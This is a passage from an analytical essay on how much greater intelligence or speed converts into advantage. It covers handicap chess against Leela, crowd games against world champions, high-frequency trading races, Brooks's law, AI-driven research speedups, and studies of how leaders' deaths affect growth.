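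Kaufman estimates that a human with an extra rook would need a rating of about 2400 to play an even classical match against Leela, and one with an extra knight would need about 2600. A rating of 2400 is typical of an international master, the title below grandmaster, and 2600 is typical of a strong grandmaster. In blitz, Leela scored as well against the top grandmasters as a player rated 2909 would in even games. So an international master with two hours to think can match Leela when given an extra rook, but most of the world's best players cannot when they have only five minutes.

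Estimates often put the strongest programs at a rating of around 3500. If that is roughly right for Leela, an extra rook makes up for a gap of about 1,100 rating points in classical chess but only about 600 in blitz. These conversions are very rough. Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes rating a top program on the human scale as virtually impossible, because people win and draw too few games against it.

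A piece also has no fixed value in rating points. Between perfect players, an extra rook would normally win the game, but a player who moves at random might never use it. Even masters found it hard to use in the Jerusalem games. Kaufman checked those games with Stockfish and found that nobody who was a rook up had won with an accuracy score below 97%, and some had lost with scores of 90% to 92%.

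Larger handicaps can also be too small for strong players to beat an engine in fast games. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat a version of Leela that gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. He reports in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly with three minutes per player. He then allowed an extra second per move, and several days later the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong won the prize with a score of 20 to 14. The next best player scored 25 to 32, and nobody else came close to an even score. Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, had a losing record on his first day.

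Kaufman thinks people with an extra queen need to be close to international master level to break even in blitz. Smaller handicaps leave less room for mistakes. A contributor to the forum thread *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* points out that a player with an extra queen can lose a piece and still be well ahead, while a player with only an extra rook who loses a piece faces a far stronger opponent on nearly equal terms.

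### Knowing how people go wrong

Raw strength does not fully explain these results. Komodo was also far stronger than any human, but it scored 33% in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters (3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses), according to Leela Chess Zero. Leela scored 83% against Lenderman. The difference is about 400 Elo points, though the opponents were different and Lenderman's match was unofficial.

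Leela's training is a likely reason. Kolby Mcgowan, one of the volunteers, explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that Leela plays hundreds of thousands of practice games, a piece down, against a program that imitates human play. The two never switch colours, so Leela is trained to predict human moves from its opponent. An ordinary program calculates as if its opponent will reply perfectly, and when it is a rook down, every move loses to perfect replies. Leela can instead choose moves that a person is likely to answer badly.

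The engine therefore avoids exchanging pieces and keeps the position complicated or blocked. In the queen-for-knight challenge, people needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it, which gave them many chances to make mistakes or run out of time. The five human winners in Jerusalem managed to exchange pieces and reach simpler endings in which their extra material was enough to win.

Leela's approach works less well when its opponents have time to check their moves. Its performance in the queen-for-knight challenge fell by more than 100 points with one extra second per move, although players had also had more practice by then. Leela often accepts a draw by repetition when it is far behind, so a player who wants only a draw has an easier task. Online results may also make Leela look stronger than it is, a suspicion raised in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, which compiles games with handicaps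 of up to a queen and two rooks.

This is good evidence for the overtaking claim, because the side with fewer resources often wins by thinking better. But its lead in skill has to be very large. Leela is probably about 1,000 points stronger than a 2500-rated grandmaster, and an extra knight is worth nearly that much in a slow game by Kaufman's estimates. Carlsen is less than 400 points stronger than the same grandmaster, so he would have little chance of winning if he gave away a knight.

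### One champion against thousands

Extra minds are another resource, but people are harder to combine than Stockfish's threads. With eight threads running together, Stockfish gained about four fifths as many points as it did with eight times as much time.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated player, played one game over the internet against a team that anybody could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. After each of Kasparov's moves, four young analysts had 12 hours to recommend replies, and the public then had 18 hours to vote. The team played the move with the most votes even if it fell short of a majority, and one move was chosen with 35% of the vote.

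Voters relied heavily on the analyst Irina Krush, who was 15 and the American women's champion. On the 10th move she recommended a move that nobody had played in a recorded game, and it put Kasparov under pressure. She also collected the best analysis from the team's online forum and updated it as members found mistakes. Grandmasters from a chess school in St Petersburg began sending her their ideas. Voters chose her recommendation every time from the 10th move to the 50th, even on the 18th, when the other three analysts preferred a different move.

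Later computer analysis proved that the position was still a theoretical draw after 50 moves. On the 54th move, the voters followed Krush's recommendation to give up a pawn, a mistake that lost the game. Étienne Bacrot, the only grandmaster among the four analysts, had recommended a move that would have kept the draw. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

The team's strength came less from its size than from a few good analysts and a way of combining their work. In 1996, Anatoly Karpov easily beat an online crowd that lacked most of these arrangements. But Kasparov's opponents also trusted one person, so when she made a mistake, the whole team made it. Kasparov had help too, since he read the team's forum during the game and sometimes consulted two advisers.

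More recent games show no simple link between a crowd's size and its result. Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024 (Paul, *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*). A year later, Magnus Carlsen drew with 143,000 people. He said they played "very, very sound chess" (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess*). That team also had expert mentors (The Week in Chess, *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*). A careful crowd can avoid bad mistakes, which is often enough for a draw, but none of these crowds beat a champion.

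### Allies, rules and turns

Anyone who starts a rook up against Leela could almost certainly win by secretly using Stockfish to choose moves. Organisers forbid this, and Kaufman would not pay the prize to anyone he suspected of it. Outside chess, finding a stronger ally is usually legal and often the best thing a weaker party can do.

Chess players also see the whole board and can't change the rules. But when Kasparov tried to run for president of Russia in 2007, the law required a meeting of at least 500 supporters to nominate him, and he withdrew after saying that nobody in Moscow would rent him a hall. His skill at chess didn't help against opponents who could keep him out of the contest.

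Chess results are also unusually easy to predict from skill because a player's rating is based on earlier games of chess. An intelligence test measures only part of what a chief executive or a politician needs, so it is bound to predict success in those jobs less well.

Finally, a fast thinker can use spare time in chess only to choose better moves. Someone who thinks ten times as fast as their opponent still gets one move per turn, whereas a trader who reacts ten times as fast as a rival can buy or sell several times before the rival acts.

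## Being faster: trading, projects and research

A trader who reacts first can take a bargain before a slower rival gets to it, so even a lead of a millionth of a second can be worth money. A researcher who works faster gets more done in a year, even if nobody else is after the same result, but would never notice a lead that small.

### How a fast trader makes money

High-frequency trading firms use computers to buy and sell shares within tiny fractions of a second. One way they profit is by trading at prices that are out of date. Suppose a dealer in London is offering 300 shares at £10.00 each.

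1. In Chicago, the price of a contract tied to an American share index jumps. Traders' computers take this to mean that the London shares are now worth £10.01.
2. The dealer's computer sends a message to withdraw the offer. At almost the same moment, several rivals' computers send orders to buy at £10.00.
3. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, in the order they arrive.
4. If the withdrawal arrives first, nobody gets the shares. If a rival's order arrives first, the rival buys them for a penny less than they are worth and can make about £3 by selling them.

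In high-frequency trading, the fastest firm can profit without knowing anything its rivals don't. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, trace this profit to the rules of the exchange. Because the exchange processes messages one at a time, one firm wins even if they all see the news at the same instant and have the same equipment. They estimated that one such trade, between index contracts in Chicago and a fund that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year. The typical opportunity in that trade shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011 but did not become less profitable, so firms had to be faster to make the same money.

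These races are hard to count because ordinary market records show only the winners. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, instead used every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies on 43 days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or to withdraw an order. They searched these 2.2 billion messages for cases where several traders went after the same price at nearly the same time and some were too late.

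Aquilina and colleagues found 537 races a day for each of the 100 largest companies, or about one a minute. Most commonly, the winner beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the first loser's, and won only because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers. The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner lost money within a second. But races made up 22% of trading in these shares. They estimate that races are worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, less certainly, about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets.

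Three firms won about 55% of the races, and six firms won 82%. The same six also had 87% of the losses, so they seem to dominate mainly because they enter many races, not because they win an unusually high share of them.

### Being fast or being faster

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a firm earns more by being fast or by being faster than others. It followed 16 firms that traded 25 large Swedish stocks between 2010 and 2014, and measured how quickly each firm could react after someone accepted one of its offers. The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 to about 10 millionths of a second.

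A firm's speed rank explained its revenue, but its reaction time in itself did not. The five fastest firms earned much more than the others, and the fastest did especially well. The fastest firm in 2010 would have been well behind by 2014 if it had kept the same speed. New firms entered over the five years, but the leading firms' share of revenue did not shrink. The newcomers were usually slower, earned less and were more likely to leave.

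Fast firms might also be better managed, which would make speed look more valuable than it is. Baron and colleagues therefore studied what happened when the Stockholm exchange introduced faster connections in 2011 and 2012. Firms that moved up the speed ranking earned more afterwards. This is better evidence that speed itself raises earnings, though firms chose whether to buy the connections.

The fastest firms captured more trades than slower ones but earned no more per krona traded. Speed let them reach more of the same small opportunities, with no sign that they judged each one better.

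### How much control this speed has bought

In these races, a trader who is a few millionths of a second faster gets the whole prize, a return far out of proportion to the lead. But the prize is small, as Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other traders about half a penny for every £100 traded.

The firms also gain almost no control over the companies whose shares they trade. Baron and colleagues found that most of them end the day holding almost no shares, and a firm without shares has no vote on who runs the company, even if it won most of that day's races for the company's shares.

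The profits could buy political influence. Aquilina and colleagues point out that the firms have billions of dollars at stake in keeping the rules as they are, and they quote an industry lobbyist who called the widespread exploitation of old prices a "myth". By 2021, regulators in several countries had investigated fast trading but had not broadly agreed on what to do about it. Lobbying may be part of the reason, but neither study measured it.

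A person needs about a fifth of a second to press a button after seeing a light, so the fastest Swedish firm's computers reacted roughly 20,000 times as fast as a human. This is one of the largest speed advantages machines have had over people in any market, and it has brought a steady income but little else. But these computers make very simple decisions, and a machine that could think through a difficult negotiation at the same speed might gain much more.

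An exchange could also remove most of the fast firms' advantage, even if they kept the same computers and engineers, by no longer serving whoever comes first. Budish and colleagues propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for perhaps a tenth of a second, then carries them out together at a single price. A firm that is 10 millionths of a second faster would benefit only if news broke in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, or one ten-thousandth of the time. If news broke earlier, the dealer could withdraw the old offer before the auction, and buyers who still wanted the shares would have to compete on price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing these races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

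### Adding people to a project

Managers usually can't make their staff think faster, and hiring more people may not get a project finished sooner. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", a rule now known as Brooks's law.

Newcomers have to learn the project from the people already working on it. Suppose four programmers each have four weeks of work left, or 16 weeks in total. Their manager adds two people, who need three weeks of full-time teaching from two of the original four. During those three weeks, the other two finish six weeks of work. All six then share the remaining ten weeks of work, which takes 1.7 weeks. The project takes 4.7 weeks to finish, instead of the four it would have taken without the new people.

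If each of the four had 40 weeks of work left, the same two newcomers would cut the remaining time from 40 weeks to about 29. The law therefore applies mostly to projects that are nearly finished, as late ones often are.

Members of larger teams also spend more time keeping each other informed. A team of five has 10 pairs of people who may need to talk, and a team of fifty has 1,225. Some steps can't be shared at all. One programmer who became six times as fast would have none of these problems. Similarly, the chess engine Stockfish gained more from extra thinking time than from the same amount of extra processing power used in parallel.

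### A proof in four days and a trial that takes years

Very large teams can still be quick when the work divides well. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That equals about 100 years of running time for a single agent.

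Cole (2026) reports in *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* that the agents then needed 17 hours for formal verification, which means writing the proof so that a computer can check every step. An agent working on a proof never has to wait for anything outside the computer, and a proof checker can catch mistakes soon after they happen. Copies of the same AI model also start with the same knowledge, which probably saves much of the teaching that Brooks worried about.

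We can't tell from one run how much using so many agents helped, since 1,000 agents might have needed ten times as long or only twice as long. The 88 hours may also not include all of the thinking. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

People took much longer to understand the proof than the agents took to find it. *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved...* (Landymore, 2026) reports that mathematicians were still trying to understand it two weeks after it appeared. Anyone who only needs to know that the result is true can rely on the computer's check, but a mathematician who wants to use the proof's ideas elsewhere has to wait until people understand them, or ask another machine.

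The day after OpenAI published the proof, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with the help of AI. The dose was part of a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a drug can be approved. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the company reports that the trial's lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. Even three years is about 300 times as long as the agents spent looking for their proof.

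AI may well have shortened the search for the drug, but the trial has to follow patients long enough to see whether their lungs get worse, which makes it the kind of slow step Amdahl's law describes. A company that invents drugs ten times as quickly will soon have ten times as many waiting for trials, unless it can find the patients, doctors and money to run more trials at once.

### What scientists do with the time they save

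Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, asked 637 scientists in Britain and the United States how AI had changed their work. Nearly half used it every day, and on average they reported saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

Of the scientists who save time by using AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output, Codreanu told Peter Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026). Someone who saves seven hours a week and spends a quarter of them checking is left with just over five. They can do a 40-hour week's work in about 35 hours, which is a useful but modest gain.

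About 44% said that over the past two years the main obstacle in their research had moved to a later stage, such as running experiments or collecting data. About 41% had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses than before, and about 25% had a shorter one. These figures are the scientists' own impressions, and the survey recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted keen users of AI. Codreanu and several of the other researchers work for Google, which sells AI. The finding about growing backlogs is more convincing because it is not what a seller of AI would most want to report.

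Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Faster reading and writing does not shorten an experiment. Still, 98% of those they surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

A longer list of ideas could help a laboratory if someone can pick out the best ones. Suppose it can test ten ideas a month and one in ten works. If AI only produces ideas twice as fast, the laboratory still makes one discovery a month, because it can't test any more of them. But if AI can also judge ideas well enough that one in five of those tested works, the laboratory makes two discoveries a month with the same equipment.

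In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu told Annelies Gamble (2026) that AI might help with this choice by scoring ideas for novelty, feasibility and likely value. The study did not assess how good the waiting hypotheses were. About half of the scientists also said that AI pushed them towards safer projects, so they might make more discoveries but less important ones.

### Marginal returns to intelligence

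In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares intelligence with the pilots in an air force. Hiring more pilots helps only while there are planes for them to fly. Economists call the gain from adding one more pilot a marginal return, and Amodei proposes asking in the same way about the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a particular task.

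He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Five things could hold it back. Cells, animals and machinery run at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where clever people have more theories than experiments can decide between. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits slow things down, and physics sets limits that nobody can get around.

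Most of these limits loosen with time. An intelligent enough researcher might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or design a trial that needs fewer patients. So Amodei expects intelligence to achieve relatively little at first and more later, as researchers find ways around the limits. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

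That guess depends heavily on Amodei's estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks that enough talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the present rate or more. He argues that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many could have been made years earlier. Biologists had known of the bacterial sequences behind CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn them into a tool.

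Both arguments are weaker than they look. Repeated success could partly reflect cumulative advantage, and researchers needed some of those 25 years for experiments. They did not show until 2007 that the sequences protect bacteria from viruses, and they could not have established that by cleverness alone.

The overall gain also depends on how the discoveries combine with everything else. Suppose new tools account for half of progress and arrive ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its current pace. If the two halves simply add up, biology moves 5.5 times as fast. If every new treatment needs a new tool and then a long trial, and the two steps currently take equal time, biology moves only 1.8 times as fast. Amodei thinks most of the rest of medicine follows from the tools, which would support the higher figure. But drugs are already waiting for trials, which supports the lower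 figure, at least in the early years.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong finds Amodei too cautious, objecting that *Machines of Loving Grace* gives no reason for AI to stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for a decade. Amodei does address this in a footnote. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the effect will be smaller than people imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish. His answer assumes that AI research has slow steps that more intelligence cannot easily remove.

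### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) uses a thought experiment to estimate how much faster AI research would go if the researchers were AIs. It compares three companies with the same total amount of computing but very different staff. An H100 is a chip used to train and run AI models.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
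|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the level of a typical researcher at a leading AI company | The usual mix | All at the level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp is an ordinary AI company of the near future. AutomatedCorp is the same company with AI researchers that think 50 times as fast, so they get 50 years of working time in each calendar year. The chips seem 50 times slower to these researchers, which is why the table lists fewer chips for AutomatedCorp.

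Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp would achieve in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, with an even larger increase in staff, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold. Their best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but AutomatedCorp only slightly better off has to explain why the two steps differ.

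This estimate already allows for steep diminishing returns. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much total working time as NormalCorp. If that makes it 20 times as productive, each doubling of working time raises productivity by only about 30%, and by less if some of the gain comes from its better staff.

The two steps could still differ a great deal, because companies choose a balance between staff and computing. Greenblatt and Lifland compare this to a wheat farm with about the right amount of water for its land. With a hundredth of the water it would grow far less wheat, but a hundred times as much would hardly help. Similarly, in the earlier example from Jones and Tonetti's formula, a tenfold gain in one of two essential tasks raised output only 1.8-fold, while cutting that task to a tenth would reduce output 5.5-fold.

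Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI companies are at such a balance point, because the computing available for research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 and has remained useful. Readers of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* (2025) on LessWrong answered that the industry had years to adapt to that growth. SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips for every researcher and would not know how to use most of them. If the industry had always worked that way, it would have automated many more of its experiments, and SlowCorp would do much better than it first seems. Some of its handicap therefore comes from the sudden change and is little evidence of what extra researchers would add.

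Another objection is that large experiments may be the bottleneck. Some methods that improve small AI models have no effect on large ones or make them worse, and even AutomatedCorp could run only a limited number of large tests. Greenblatt replied that it could aim for smaller models and run more tests near their full size. He also pointed out that several important methods that worked on small models also worked on large ones. His critics doubted that anybody could have developed today's reasoning models by experimenting only on the tiny models of 2019.

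Greenblatt and Lifland offer one more argument for treating the two steps alike. They imagine aliens who think 50 times as slowly as humans and have no researchers better than our typical ones. NormalCorp would look to these aliens the way AutomatedCorp looks to us, and they might be just as sure that extra speed would hardly help. This is a good reason not to assume that returns to speed run out at human speed. But it doesn't show that returns continue beyond that, since they would have to run out at some speed. Experiments that vary the number or speed of researchers while holding computing fixed would be more informative than these intuitions.

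Even if the twentyfold guess is right, how much power the speed brings depends on how close the rivals are. Suppose one company reaches this stage three months before another. By the time the second company arrives, the first has made five years' worth of ordinary progress in AI methods. If both then move equally fast, the second company stays three months behind on the calendar. In those three months, the leader could write and test a lot of software, but it could not finish a three-year drug trial.

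## What changes when a leading person dies or is absent

Sudden deaths and illnesses come close to an experiment that removes presidents, chief executives or star scientists at random. Most other changes of leader are misleading evidence, because events often cause them. American voters are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom than during a recession, and coups are rarer in countries whose economies are growing fast. If a president loses office because of a recession and the economy then recovers, the successor may get the credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash, however, has little to do with the state of the economy. If growth then changes by more than usual, the change of leader is the likely reason.

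### When a head of state dies

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, listed the 1,108 national leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of these, 77 died in office from natural causes or in accidents, and 57 of the deaths were suitable for study. For each one, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

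Economic growth changed sharply after some of the deaths. China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash. But the average change across all 57 deaths was almost exactly zero, as expected if good leaders are as likely to die as bad ones. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed more than usual in either direction.

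Growth also jumps about for reasons that have nothing to do with leaders. If it varies from year to year with an SD of σ, luck alone gives the difference between two five-year averages a variance (the square of the SD) of 2σ²/5. If one SD of leader quality adds θ to yearly growth, replacing a leader with an unrelated successor adds another 2θ². The actual variance was 1.312 times what luck predicts, which gives

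θ = σ × √(0.312 / 5)

In these countries σ was about 6 percentage points, so θ is about 1.5 points a year. After ten years under a leader one standard deviation better than average, a country would be about 16% richer than under an average leader. "Quality" in this formula means only a leader's effect on growth.

The statistical evidence is good but not overwhelming. Depending on the test, changes this large would occur by chance about 2% or 6% of the time. When Jones and Olken pretended that each leader had died five or six years earlier, they found no unusual changes.

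The effect seemed to depend on institutions. For autocrats, θ was 2.1 points, and the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or legislature to constrain the ruler. Jones and Olken detected no effect on growth for democratic leaders. Inflation also changed unusually after the deaths of autocrats, but not after the deaths of democratic leaders.

### Dictators, democrats and doubtful data

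The difference between autocracies and democracies depends on which release of the growth data is used. *Is Newer Better?* (Johnson, Larson and colleagues, 2009) repeated the analysis with the next release and found that the deaths of autocrats no longer had a detectable effect, while the deaths of democratic leaders did. The overall effect remained, but it was weaker when the paper also left out the first year or two after the death. Revisions to these data can be very large. In one release, Equatorial Guinea was the slowest-growing of 40 African countries between 1975 and 1999, and in the next it was the second fastest.

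The original result for democracies was weak in any case, because it covered only 22 leaders. Easterly and Pennings (2017) suggest in *Shrinking dictators* that this may have been too few to reveal a real effect.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a larger sample by including all leaders, not just those who died. They shuffled the order in which each country's leaders served, kept the length of each term, and checked whether growth fitted the real terms better than the shuffled ones. It did, and the difference was larger in autocracies. Using the same method, they found evidence that American state governors influence crime and public spending but not overall prosperity, and no evidence that mayors have a similar influence.

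Berry and Fowler also worry that a sudden death may disrupt a country, which would change its growth even if all leaders were equally good. They cite Timothy Besley and colleagues, who found that growth is on average 0.2 points lower in the five years after an unexpected change of leader. Berry and Fowler's method is much less sensitive to disruption, but it doesn't have the benefit of the random timing of deaths. Since the two methods have different weaknesses and both find an effect, national leaders probably do influence growth. Autocrats plausibly influence it more, but this is less certain.

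Identifying which leaders were good is much harder. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions to growth of 650 leaders who had held office for at least three years, and could distinguish only about 45 of them from zero. A country's average growth under a leader is such a noisy measure of the leader's contribution that the paper shrinks it by about a factor of six. If growth was 3 percentage points higher than expected, the best guess is that the leader contributed about half a point. Assuming that all leaders are equally good produces smaller errors than taking their growth records at face value.

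Seretse Khama of Botswana made the largest positive contribution to economic growth of any leader. Raoul Cédras, a general whose coup in Haiti led to crippling foreign sanctions, made the most clearly negative one. Using data from 1858 to 2010, Rizio and Skali (2020) found autocrats with above-average growth only about as often as chance would predict. Famous growth-friendly autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, are therefore weak evidence for what a clever ruler with unchecked power can do.

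### When the assassin misses

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) covers leaders' effects on political institutions and war rather than growth, using 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004. Once someone has fired a gun or thrown a bomb, whether the leader dies depends a lot on luck, although the timing of attempts is not random because assassins often strike in times of crisis. In 1939, Adolf Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off that would probably have killed him. He had a train to catch because bad weather had stopped him from flying.

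Jones and Olken compared the 59 assassination attempts that killed the leader with failed attempts in which the assassin used the weapon. A move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt, and the difference remained ten years later. Later changes of leader were also 19 percentage points more likely to follow the law. In democracies, whether the leader lived or died made no detectable difference to the country's institutions.

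The results for war were less clear. Small conflicts seemed to get worse after a leader's death. Large wars seemed to end sooner, but the evidence for this was weak. Jones and Olken found no sign that an assassination makes a new war more likely.

The 13-point difference could arise because an autocrat's death makes a move to democracy more likely or because autocrats who survive crack down on their opponents. Jones and Olken's best estimate is that the deaths account for most of the difference, but this depends on comparing years with and without assassination attempts, which also differ in other ways. Natural deaths of autocrats also made political change more likely, but by much less. One possible reason is that a visibly ill ruler has time to arrange the succession.

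Democracies have rules for replacing a president who dies, and those rules usually keep working. In some autocracies, much of the system depends on the ruler. This gives the ruler a great deal of power while alive, but it can also mean that what they built does not last.

### Chief executives in hospital

A company is more like a democracy in this respect, since its board can appoint a new chief executive. Gabaix and Landier's model implies that a large firm should lose almost no value if it replaces one top manager with another. However, Jenter, Matveyev and Roth found in *Good and Bad CEOs* (2024) that share prices reacted very differently to the deaths of different chief executives. Firms tended to gain value when an old chief executive died. The reactions also predicted how the firms performed afterwards, so investors seem to have known which managers were good.

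Jenter and colleagues conclude that chief executives matter, but that many of them reduce the value of their firms. The best candidates may still differ little from one another. Gabaix and Landier assume that boards choose well, but a board that keeps a failing chief executive too long can gain a lot from an ordinary replacement.

Illness offers another kind of test, because the chief executive usually keeps the job and comes back. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) studied 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012. It measured absence by the days a chief executive spent in hospital, and compared each firm with itself under the same chief executive. Firms did worse while their chief executives were ill, with significant effects on profitability and investment. The effects were larger for younger chief executives, in growing or family-controlled firms, and in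 industries that depend heavily on skilled staff. Hospital stays by other senior managers had no similar effect.

The comparison with other managers is useful because stress from trouble at a firm might make its chief executive ill. If that explained the result, other senior managers' illnesses should coincide with bad results too. In an earlier paper (2010), the same researchers found that firms also did worse after a death in the chief executive's immediate family, but not after the death of a board member. A grieving chief executive keeps the full authority of the post, so the firm is presumably missing the executive's time and attention.

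The hospital study shows that somebody needs to do the chief executive's job, but it doesn't show how much the people who could do it differ. In the same way, a train stops when its driver falls ill, even if every other driver on the line could drive it just as well. INSEAD (2020), the business school where Bennedsen works, also describes the firms as small and medium-sized. The chief executive of such a firm may deal with the main customers in person, which the head of a very large company seldom does.

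### Managers who change firms

Another way to separate a manager's influence from the firm's is to follow managers who change jobs, as Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar did in *Managing with Style* (2003). If a manager borrows heavily at one company and then at another, the manager is probably the reason. Bertrand and Schoar found that differences between managers explained a significant part of the variation in how firms invested, borrowed and organised themselves.

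When a firm's policy changes after a new manager arrives, the manager may not be the cause. A board that already wants to cut debt may hire someone known for cutting debt. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce therefore looked separately at departures that had nothing to do with the firm's situation in *Managers with and without Style* (2013). Policies changed no more than usual after those departures, but they changed more than usual after other departures, which suggests that boards often choose a manager with the new policy in mind. Fee and colleagues also found no sign that managers carried a style from one employer to the next.

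They also consider the standard statistical test unsuitable for this purpose, and Berry and Fowler show why. Good years tend to come in runs, so anyone in charge during a run looks talented. When Berry and Fowler randomly shuffled the terms of American mayors, the made-up terms still appeared to explain 61% of the variation in city employment.

After allowing for this, Berry and Fowler found little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance, although they found clear effects for sports coaches. But their test can easily miss an effect that accounts for only 5% of the variation. Their finding is therefore evidence against the idea that chief executives largely determine how well firms do, but not against the small differences in Gabaix and Landier's model.

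### When a star scientist dies

A famous scientist can dominate a field despite having no formal authority over other people's research. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died early. After the deaths, the scientists' collaborators published much less in those fields, while other researchers published more, by 8.6% on average according to the working paper.

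Many of these other researchers had not worked in the field before. They drew on different earlier work, and their articles were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a living star, and that stars tend to keep their position "a bit too long". So a star's influence extends well beyond their own papers and includes keeping other people's ideas out. This can happen without the star intending it, since newcomers may doubt that they can compete.

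The economist Fabian Waldinger used the Nazi government's dismissal of scientists to study what scientists contribute to the people around them. In April 1933 the government passed a law that it used to remove Jewish and politically unwanted people from public posts. By 1940 it had dismissed more than 1,000 scientists, according to Clarivate, a company that provides data on scientific publications. Because the government chose them for their ancestry or politics, some departments lost many excellent researchers and others lost none, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

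For *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger collected data on physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. Losing brilliant colleagues in their own department did not make professors less productive, but losing good co-authors did harm their work. Doctoral students suffered badly when the quality of their department fell, probably because they had few contacts elsewhere.

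Some of the dismissed chemists moved to the United States. Moser, Voena and Waldinger, in *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, found that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. Most of the gain came from new researchers entering those fields rather than from higher output by people already there. New researchers therefore entered fields both after the émigrés arrived and after the life scientists died, probably because the émigrés brought knowledge that few Americans had, while the life scientists had dominated their fields.

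### Was it intelligence?

None of these studies measured the intelligence of the people who died, fell ill or lost their posts. The leader quality in Jones and Olken's study could be sound beliefs, honesty, energy or good advisers as easily as intelligence. China's growth rose after Mao's death largely because his successors moved towards markets, which did not require them to be cleverer than Mao.

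Mao's record also shows that a leader can have a large effect without getting what he wants. He had the power to force hundreds of millions of people into collective farming, but he presumably did not want the poor economic growth that followed. Better judgement might have helped him use his office well, but his mistakes did so much harm because he held that office. A ruler's ability has a larger effect in a larger country, just as a chief executive's does in a larger firm.

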